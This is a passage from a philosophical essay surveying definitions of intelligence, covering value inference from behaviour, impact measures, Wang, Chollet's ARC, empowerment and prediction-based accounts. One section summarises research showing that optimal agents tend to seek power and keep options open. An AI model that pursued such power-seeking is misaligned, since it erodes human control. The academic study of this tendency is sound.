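Two minus signs add only a few bits to a program, so neither the visitor who wants coins nor her reversed twin can start out much more probable than the other, as with the frog that reverses a mind's conclusions. Because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation, no observation will change those odds.

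The habit explanation is also very short. Any pair of planner and reward describes a policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. The pair of the bare policy and a reward of zero therefore can't be much longer than the shortest pair that produces the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer, though they present this as a conjecture. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account of what these buyers want has to specify how much of each price was bias and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, which can't be determined from the prices alone.

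A critic on LessWrong objected that a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one available. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might do so using the person's actual wants and planning. The critic also thought the argument proved too much. One could describe the physical universe with laws that do nothing and an initial state that lists everything that will happen, but physicists don't give up Occam's razor because of that.

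The critic is right that nobody has shown the sensible explanation to be longer than necessary. But the minus signs cause more trouble here than in physics. Two superfluous minus signs in a physical law don't change its predictions, whereas the visitor's friend has to decide whether to give her coins or take them. If one explanation were a few bits shorter, that would favour one answer, but a change of reference machine could reverse such a small difference.

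### What people add to what they see

People do infer what others want, and other people often confirm that they are right. Armstrong addresses this in the essay *Is my result wrong*. He thinks humans have similar mental equipment for empathy, so two people observing a third reach similar conclusions about what that person wants, and the person agrees. This shared equipment supplies the assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't. It works best on typical people in ordinary circumstances. Armstrong considers the aliens of *Star Trek* more typical in this sense than the people of seventh-century China, because the aliens are only slight variations on modern humans. An anti-inductive reasoner would be much less typical than either.

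A commenter replied that the same argument could prove that computers have no files. Values, like files, are part of a rough description that helps people predict a complicated thing, and a little common sense connects the description with the physical facts. The commenter suggested starting by assuming that a person's actions serve their values better than most of the alternatives.

That assumption eliminates the visitor who wants to lose coins and always picks the worst option for that goal. But the anti-Laplacian visitor wants coins and guesses white at an urn full of red balls. She takes the worse of her two options, so an observer who assumes she is competent will conclude that she wants to lose. An observer who always assumes competence will never discover an incompetent agent, because each one will look like a competent agent with unusual preferences. The circularity is a serious problem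 here because the dispute was about whether a mind could be systematically wrong.

If the visitor groaned each time she lost, that would suggest she wants to win. *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that favours one pair of planner and reward over another when both produce the same behaviour. One example is the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. This has to be assumed because groaning is also behaviour, and a thoroughly anti-rational visitor might groan after getting what she wanted. The essay also notes that humans sometimes lie.

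Looking inside an agent can help show what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong poker hand against Bob. Only one pair of hidden cards would beat it, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he may have them. Alice can call or fold. She might want to win his money or to flatter him by losing, and one reward is exactly the negative of the other. She calls. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him. Both versions of Alice are rational, but they want different things and judge Bob's hand differently.

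Reading a program this way requires confidence that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning. Even a full description of a program may not be enough to tell what it wants. *Humans have no values* gives the example of a simple machine whose entire program is to press one button until someone outside presses a switch, and then to press a second button until someone presses the switch again. The machine might want to press the first button, with the switch forcing it to stop. It might equally have wanted to press the second button all along, with the switch freeing it to do so, or the switch might change what it wants.

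Under Lewis's method, "what the machine wants" refers to nothing, because several rewards fit this machine equally well. He could hope for a better result with people. He expected multiple fits to be a problem for anyone who tried to define terms in purely observational language, but he allowed definitions to use any words people already understood, which would include words for brains, upbringing and evolution. Even so, the interpreter in *Radical Interpretation* needed a normative assumption, the principle of charity, as well as the facts about Karl.

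The evidential complaint is therefore valid in a limited form. It rules out any attempt to derive both aims and competence from behaviour alone, but it is much weaker when there is independent evidence of what the agent wants. The threat definition avoids the complaint only by counting anything with large effects, including asteroids. To exclude asteroids, the speaker has to identify some result that a system is good at bringing about, which makes the definition open to the same complaint.

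### Poisons, weeds and lists

Chocolate can kill a dog in amounts that do a person no harm, so whether it is poisonous depends on whom one has in mind. "Poisonous" still isn't circular, because a toxicologist can find out what a substance does to dogs without first deciding whether it is a poison. In the same way, a speaker can define a class of systems by their effects on whatever the speaker values. The comparison answers the conceptual objection, and it suggests that naming who is affected would remove the relativity. For example, whether a system threatens Armok_GoB's values has a definite answer that doesn't depend on who asks.

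"Weed" may be a closer comparison than "poisonous". A weed is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it, so a rose is a weed in a wheat field but not in a flower bed. Someone who hears a plant called a weed learns a lot about what the gardener wants but almost nothing about the plant. Groups of poisons share chemical properties that explain why they kill, such as blocking cells from using oxygen. But viruses, asteroids and superintelligent machines can all threaten a person's values, and they have little in common apart from the danger.

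Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of intelligence involves values. They call intelligence a thick concept, like health or well-being, because it both describes a thing and evaluates it. For example, OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence in terms of "economically valuable work", which leaves out work that nobody pays for. Some researchers require a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, while others exclude physical tasks, and each choice reflects a view about which abilities matter.

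Judgements of rationality also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If so, switching from threats to rationality doesn't remove the relativity. A set of tasks chosen by a group is still less relative than "my values", because the group can publish the tasks and everyone can then apply the same standard, while "my values" refers to something different for each speaker.

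A speaker could fix that by replacing "my values" with an explicit list, such as human survival, freedom from serious pain and the safety of people's homes. Two people who accept the list and agree about the facts will reach the same verdict, even if one of them cares only about paperclips. The conceptual complaint disappears too, because the list mentions deaths, pain and houses but not values. The only remaining relativity is in the choice of list, which people can argue about openly.

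When the list replaces the word "values", the definition picks out things that are likely to kill people, hurt them or destroy their homes, and few people would consider that a definition of intelligence.

### Threat as a loss of ability

Alexander Turner's *Reframing Impact*, an essay series begun in 2019, gives a more general account of what a threat takes away. Turner says an event has an impact on an agent to the extent that it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. Turner uses the term "attainable utility" for what the agent could get from its present position.

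Suppose a visitor knows that every ball in the urn is red, has three guesses left and can win a coin with each. Her attainable utility is 3 coins. If the stallholder swaps all the balls for white ones and tells her, the physical change is large, but she can still win 3 coins, so the impact on her is zero. If he instead closes the stall after one more guess, she can win only 1 coin, so the impact is a loss of 2 coins.

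This answers the conceptual complaint, since the calculation needs only a reward and a set of possible actions, and so works even for a goal that no mind has ever had. It also reduces relativity, because some events interfere with nearly every goal. Someone who wants to collect pebbles and someone who wants to cure diseases lose equally badly if an asteroid kills them both. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli tested a related idea in small simulated worlds by penalising an artificial agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. The penalty made the agent more careful about side effects even when those other goals were random.

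Averaging over goals can even avoid the choice between R and −R. Suppose a visitor to the stall wants either to win coins or to avoid winning any. Before the stall closes, she can reach any total from 0 to 3, and afterwards only 0 or 1. The most she can win falls by 2, and she can still avoid winning any, so the two goals together lose 2, whichever one is hers. But if a thief steals ten coins that she was only going to count, one goal loses exactly what the other gains. The average doesn't change, so we can't say the theft harmed her unless we know that she wanted the coins.

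The account also has to define "ability". An anti-Laplacian visitor who has seen nine red balls could win 3 coins by saying "red" three times, but she will say "white". Closing the stall costs her 2 coins if the standard is how a perfect player would play, but nothing if it is how she would play. An observer who uses her own play as the standard has to separate how well she plays from what she wants, so the evidential complaint applies again.

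The harmless genius still doesn't qualify, since a mathematician who only proves theorems takes nothing from anybody. The comparison with poison suggests a repair. A sealed bottle of cyanide is poisonous even if nobody opens it, because it would kill anybody who drank it. Similarly, one could count a system as sufficiently intelligent if it *would* threaten the speaker's values if it wanted to. The mathematician would then qualify, but the virus and the asteroid wouldn't, because they have no wants that could be changed. An agent that is anti-inductive about everything wouldn't qualify in a steady world either, because it would keep trying the attacks that had always failed.

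These verdicts are much more sensible, and they are close to those the goal-achievement definition gives when the real world is the only environment. But the repair depends on what the mathematician's planner would do with a different reward, and everything she has ever done fits two explanations. She may prove theorems because she wants to, in which case she might break into hospital computers if she wanted that instead. Or proving theorems may be a habit that doesn't depend on her wants, in which case different wants wouldn't change what she does.

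## Intelligence as adaptation, open options or prediction, 1995 to 2026

If a definition of intelligence didn't depend on wants or values, nobody would need to find out what the mathematician wants. Several researchers have tried to write such a definition, based on how a system changes with experience, how many futures are open to it, or how accurate its forecasts are. Most of these definitions still depend on goals or values at some point, often through a choice that looks purely technical.

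### Adapting with too little knowledge

The computer scientist Pei Wang proposed the adaptation definition in 1995 and defended it in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen reports in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) that 56% of experts in a 2018 survey agreed with Wang's definition, the most support for any of the nine definitions in the survey.

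"Insufficient" means that the system's processing power is fixed, that tasks can arrive at any moment and have to be done in limited time, and that nothing restricts what the system may be told or asked. A fairground visitor is in this position if she has ten seconds to guess, can't remember every draw, and knows that the stallholder may change the game. A pocket calculator has a complete procedure for every sum it accepts, so it doesn't meet these conditions, and Wang regards such machines as useful but unintelligent.

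AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it fails the same test because it needs unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter thought that resource limits had no place in a definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited and unlimited resources differ fundamentally, and that the first kind doesn't necessarily become more like the second as its resources grow. The rat example is a good objection to ranking systems by how few resources they use, but Wang only requires that a system can cope when its resources are insufficient.

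Wang uses "adaptation" to mean change within the lifetime of one system, which excludes the flu virus, whose strains change by mutation and selection. This also answers most of Chen's complaint that the definition would make tardigrades intelligent because they survive extreme cold. Their tolerance is inborn, so Wang would call it instinct.

He also means the attempt to do better, whether or not it succeeds. A change is adaptive if the system's past experience supports it, on the assumption that the future will be similar. Suppose nine red balls have come out. A visitor who bets on red has adapted even if the tenth ball is white, while the anti-Laplacian visitor, who bets on white, has not adapted even if she wins.

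Wang's book chapter *A New Approach Toward AI* distinguishes three kinds of system. An instinctive system always behaves the same way. An erratic system changes its behaviour, but not in response to experience. An adaptive system changes in response to experience and tries to do its tasks better, assuming that the future will be like the past. The anti-Laplacian visitor fits none of these descriptions. Her guesses depend on what she has seen and she is trying to win, but she assumes that the future will be unlike the past. She is therefore not intelligent by definition, much as Strawson's counter-inductivist is not reasonable by definition. Wang writes that a system can assume the future will be like the past but that nothing guarantees it, and he doesn't claim to have answered Hume.

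The non-learner is an instinctive system, at least if its goals stay the same. Wang grants that instinct is better in a world that never changes, because it is simpler and more efficient. Systems that defeat prediction fall into all three groups. The lamp that contradicts its forecasts is instinctive, a person who throws dice is erratic, and the rats that turned to random choice when their other strategies failed were adaptive.

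A visitor facing the stallholder who always produces the other colour might revise her rule sensibly after every loss and still never win a coin. She would nevertheless be intelligent by Wang's definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight, which would better match how people talk about animals and human experts.

The definition already involved goals, since an adaptive system has tasks that it tries to do better. In another section of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". The observer's values don't matter, because the goals are the system's own, but the observer still has to know what they are. If the visitor who bets on white after nine reds wants to lose, her bet is a good adaptation. Wang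 can avoid this difficulty with the machines he designs, because he knows their tasks, but he can't avoid it with a stranger at a fairground.

The observer's priorities matter more when Wang compares degrees of intelligence. Other things being equal, he ranks a system higher if it adapts faster, accepts more forms of input or uses its resources better. If one system adapts faster and another accepts more forms of input, somebody has to decide which advantage matters more.

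### Skill, and what it cost to learn

A developer can make almost any system good at a task by building in enough knowledge or giving it enough practice. François Chollet, a software engineer, therefore argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since. His formula is:

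I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω × θ × Σ<sub>C</sub> p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers every task T in a chosen range. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. C is a course of practice that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The other three terms compare the system with the shortest program that solves the task:

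- P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system contains before any practice.
- E, for experience, is the relevant and new information it receives during practice, divided by the program's length.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing if one has both the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have been perfect in practice.

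Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. A learner starts with 20 of those bits and gets the other 80 from practice, so P is 0.2 and E is 0.8. The simplest program that would have been perfect in practice contains only half of those 80 bits, so GD is 0.4. The ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. A slower learner that has to see some of the material again receives 120 bits from practice, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.2), or about 0.29.

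Chollet illustrates the difficulty of generalising with three points on a line. The first, at −0.75, is labelled "false", and the second, at 0.15, is labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fit both is "true if greater than zero". The third point, at −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet acknowledges that this seems to conflict with Occam's razor. He explains that the simplest rule for past cases may throw away information needed for future cases.

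At the fairground, if every ball is red in both practice and the test, the simplest rule for the practice, "say red", also passes the test. GD is then zero and the task adds nothing to anyone's score, so the anti-Laplacian visitor loses nothing by failing it. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, gives such steady worlds a lot of weight.

She also gains little from surprises. She passes if the practice balls are red and the test balls are white, but GD excludes what was built into the system, and an agent with a built-in habit of reversing patterns needs almost no further information to get from "say red" to "say white". For a similar reason, the non-learner gets no credit. It can pass only tests whose solutions it already contains, and if it contains the shortest solution, GD is zero.

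Chollet tests a fixed program after practice has ended. No fixed program can win more than half the time against an opponent who knows the program, such as the stallholder who contradicts every guess. If passing requires winning more often than that, no system can pass, so the task is outside every system's range and doesn't lower any system's score.

The anti-inductive reasoner does badly on Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An anti-inductive reasoner could find the rule, but would expect it to fail on the new grid because it had worked in every example.

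Chollet's account makes it hard to say whether this solver lacks knowledge or intelligence. His tests assume that everyone starts with the basic knowledge that infants have, such as that objects don't just stop existing, and he accepts that systems without it will be at a disadvantage. But he regards assumptions about how to learn, such as that things are continuous in space and time, as part of intelligence itself. An anti-inductive reasoner rejects both the knowledge and the assumptions, and Chollet admits that the line between them is partly subjective.

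*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether anyone can measure generalisation. The measure's formula cannot be calculated exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models have nearly reached the top score on the first version of ARC, and asks whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles.

Chen objects that under Chollet's definition intelligence would decline with age, because children learn some things more efficiently than adults. This is a fair point about how people ordinarily use the word, since they give adults credit for what they know. Chen also claims that the definition assumes unlimited data, but Chollet's formula divides by experience, so a learner that needs more data scores lower.

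Chollet's definition openly depends on values. He calls ω its "subjective frame of reference" and would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. He thinks that any measure of intelligence needs some range of tasks and that human tasks are the only range people can currently assess. An observer with different interests could keep the formula, change ω and get a different ranking.

### Counting reachable futures

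Another approach ignores tasks and asks how much an agent can influence what happens to it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005 and called it empowerment. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, it treats the world as a communication channel that carries information from the agent's actions to its later observations. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

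empowerment = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what it observes afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the actions. If each action always leads to the same observation, the maximum equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

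A hypothetical agent on a grid must try to move north, south, east or west at every turn. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. It observes only which cell it ends up in.

| Where the agent starts | Cells it can be in after one move | Empowerment | Cells it can be in after two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
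| Dead end of a long corridor | 2 | 1.00 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Sealed cell | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the dead end, three of the four moves hit a wall and have the same result, so they count as one. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last action leads to another. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by choosing the last action half the time.

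These probabilities are used only to calculate the capacity and don't predict what anyone will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls them "a device for scoring the state". So a grandmaster, an anti-inductive reasoner and a non-learner in the same cell, with the same senses and possible moves, all have the same empowerment.

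*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the connection between agent and environment. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, similarly attribute intelligence to an agent and its context together. In their view, an agent can't perform tasks apart from its context, just as a battery, a wire or a socket can't light a bulb alone. But this similarity doesn't make empowerment a good measure of intelligence, because the three agents in the cell share a context and differ in what they do with it.

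The difference shows up if they try to increase their empowerment, which requires predicting where their moves will lead. An anti-inductive agent would expect a door to be locked because it had always opened, and a wall to give way because it had always stopped the agent, so it could easily walk into a dead end while looking for more options.

Being hard to predict is different from being hard to control. The lamp contradicts its forecasts, so anyone who enters one has complete control over the colour. That is 1 bit of empowerment, the most that two colours allow. A small trader in a large market may forecast some things about prices but has almost no empowerment over them.

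Empowerment needs no reward, but someone has to choose which observations count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the relevant parts of the future. If the agent on the grid could sense only whether it had moved east or west, it would have no empowerment in a north–south corridor. The measure also treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. A painter who can choose among 1,024 patterns for a wall has 10 bits of empowerment, while a doctor who can decide only whether an epidemic ends has 1 bit. For the doctor to score higher, someone would have to choose a sensor that ignores most of the differences between the patterns.

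### Forces towards open futures

In "Causal Entropic Forces" (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that keeping futures open could itself produce intelligent behaviour. They considered all the paths a system might take over a certain period and calculated the entropy of those paths, which is higher when the possible futures are more numerous and more evenly likely. They then simulated a force that pushes the system in whatever direction raises this entropy fastest:

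F = T ∇S

S is the entropy of the possible paths, ∇S is the direction and rate of its steepest increase, and T sets the strength of the force.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's first simulation, a particle in a box moved to the middle, where no wall restricted its paths. In the second, a cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it balanced, because an upright pole can easily move into many other positions. They modelled two others on tests of animal intelligence. In these, discs completed tasks that nobody had given them as goals. A large disc used a small one to free a third from a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and two discs in separate compartments together brought an object within reach.

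The physicist Hilbert Kappen objected that if time passes in discrete steps and the random noise is the same everywhere, the path entropy is the same in every state and the force disappears. If so, the results depend a good deal on how the model represents noise and boundaries.

The discs also didn't have to work out their possible paths, because the simulation computed those paths from the true laws of motion. Even a non-learner could behave this way if somebody supplied the right laws. An agent that had to rely on its own anti-inductive forecasts would be pushed towards whatever it wrongly expected to keep its futures open. The theory doesn't imply unpredictability either, since anyone who knows the force can predict that the pole will end up upright.

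As a definition of intelligence, the theory does not easily account for people who give up options to get what they want. In chess, delivering checkmate ends all possible continuations of the game, while shuffling pieces back and forth keeps thousands open. The modeller also chooses which moving parts the force acts on and how far into the future to calculate it, and these choices could change which action looks intelligent.

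### Averaging over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four co-authors, defines a more goal-based measure called POWER. It is the reward an agent could obtain from its present position if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent can move to any of *N* cells and will then stay there forever. Each possible goal gives every cell a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Here the agent's POWER is the best cell's reward averaged over all possible goals, which is *N*/(*N* + 1). That is 0.80 with four cells, 0.67 with two and 0.50 with one.

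The measure explains why the same first step can be best for very different goals. Suppose the left-hand door leads to one cell and the right-hand door to three. If the rewards are random, the best of the four cells is behind the right-hand door three times out of four. Turner and his co-authors proved more generally that, in environments with suitable symmetries, the choice that keeps more options open is best for most goals.

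Like empowerment, POWER describes a position. It assumes perfect play, so an anti-inductive reasoner, a non-learner and a grandmaster in the same position score the same, and the lamp has no options to average over. POWER becomes more informative if it uses the agent's actual play instead. At a stall with only red balls, the anti-Laplacian visitor says "white" when she wants coins and gets none. If she wanted to avoid winning, she would say "red", expecting to lose, and win every time. She fails at both goals, while a competent visitor succeeds at both and someone who tosses a coin does half as well as possible at each.

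So an observer could distinguish her from a competent visitor who is trying to lose, without knowing her actual goal. But, as with the mathematician, the observer would need to know how she would act if she had a different goal. Experimenters can sometimes test this in an artificial agent by giving it new goals, though testing it in a person or an animal is much harder.

Choosing how much weight the average gives each goal is a value judgment. If the only bread in the world is behind the left-hand door and most of the goals require bread, that door offers more POWER even though it leads to fewer cells. Treating every arrangement of rewards as equally likely is also a choice, because a uniform average, like the one in the no-free-lunch theorems, is an assumption about which cases matter.

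### Information that keeps a system in existence

David Wolpert, who proved some of those theorems, looked for a standard that a system supplies for itself. In "Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics" (2018), he and Artemy Kolchinsky asked which of the information a system has about its environment helps it to go on existing. They offered the answer as a theory of meaning and agency rather than of intelligence. The calculation works as follows:

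1. Choose a system, an environment and a period of time.
2. Calculate how well the system maintains itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest using low entropy, because a living thing keeps itself within a small set of states and tends to leave that set when it dies.
3. Scramble the correlations between the system and its environment at the start, change nothing else, and calculate the result again.
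4. The difference between the two results is the value of the information. The smallest amount of information that preserves the original result is the semantic information.

Suppose a bird has 3 bits of information about which of eight bushes has berries, and 1 bit about whether a distant flag is up or down. Only the 3 bits are semantic, because the bird may starve if they are scrambled, while scrambling the other bit makes no difference to its survival. A rock has no semantic information, because although it can last for a million years, its survival doesn't depend on its state being correlated with anything outside it.

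An anti-inductive bird gives the opposite result. If the berries are always in the same bush, it remembers the bush correctly, avoids it and never eats. Scrambling its memory makes it avoid a random bush and pick one of the other seven, so it finds the berries one time in eight. The value of its information is negative, because the bird would live longer if it knew less. This measure shows more clearly than most of the others that the bird has the facts but uses them backwards.

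A system that does not learn can still have semantic information if it inherits a body or a habit that fits its surroundings, as the flu virus does. For systems that defeat prediction, the measure depends on why they do it. A hare that zigzags only when it notices a fox relies on information about the fox, while the lamp lasts just as long no matter what anyone forecasts.

The calculation doesn't include anyone's preferences, but someone has to choose which system's survival to measure and over what period. A Pacific salmon returns to the river where it hatched, spawns and dies. If the system is one fish over a few months, the information that guides it home may shorten its life, but if the system is the salmon population over a century, the same information is essential. The same question arises when people give their lives for their children, and physics doesn't determine whether the parent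 or the family is the right unit.

### Predicting, and benefiting from it

In a January 2026 paper, Chen judges definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four requirements for replacing a vague everyday concept with a scientific one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Chen examines six existing definitions and finds the ability to predict the most promising but insufficient. A weather-forecasting system predicts well, but few people call it intelligent. The ability to predict also doesn't distinguish between two people who both foresee rain when only one of them takes an umbrella.

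*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) lists motivation as a requirement for intelligence, along with prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. It treats motivation as separate from prediction because a purely predictive model doesn't rank any outcome as better than another.

Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. In one example, two people expect a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent.

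Chen also divides prediction into two kinds. Reactive prediction is a quick response to an event, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. Spontaneous prediction needs no trigger and includes planning, forming hypotheses and revising probabilities as news arrives. A non-learner can at best manage the reactive kind. If 90% of the balls are red and the non-learner was built to expect this, it will predict well and win coins, but if the stallholder changes the urn, it will never discover the change.

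The anti-inductive reasoner fails both halves of the definition in a steady world and passes both at stalls where the colours alternate. Whether it counts as intelligent therefore depends on the choice of environment, as it does under Legg and Hutter's definition, but this definition has no rule for weighting environments. Chen also says that someone who thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent even if their predictions are poor. An anti-inductive inventor might think of fifty ways to cross a river and then reject every one that had worked before. Chen's remark suggests that this inventor can count as intelligent, but the definition excludes them.

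Prediction and achieving goals are closely connected in some settings. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that is good at long, varied goals must contain an accurate predictive model. The reverse doesn't hold, because the weather system predicts accurately without being good at such goals.

Chen's definition deals well with systems that defeat prediction. It excludes the lamp, which forecasts nothing and gains nothing, and dice, which defeat prediction without forecasting. Scriven's agent qualifies because it works out what the predictor expects and benefits by doing something else. The stallholder also qualifies, because he calculates the visitor's next guess and keeps his coins.

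"Benefit" reintroduces values, and Chen admits that judgements about it are partly subjective. In the paper's example, an animal licking its wound looks intelligent to an observer who thinks licking helps and unintelligent to one who thinks it causes infection. But that disagreement is factual, and a vet could settle it. Cases where people want different things are harder. Chen lets each subject supply its own standard, so a person who suffers for the sake of their family can still benefit in the relevant sense. An observer then has to discover that standard, so the evidential form of the circularity complaint applies again.

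In Chen's proposed test for a laundry robot, the tester avoids this by choosing the standard in advance. The tester asks the robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then measures how wet they are at the end. Dry clothes count as the benefit because they are what the tester wants.

Still, asking for the forecast separately is useful. Suppose two visitors at the all-red urn both bet on white and lose. When asked which colour is coming, the anti-Laplacian visitor says "white", and the visitor who wants to lose says "red". If both answer honestly, their forecasts show which of them has misjudged the urn.
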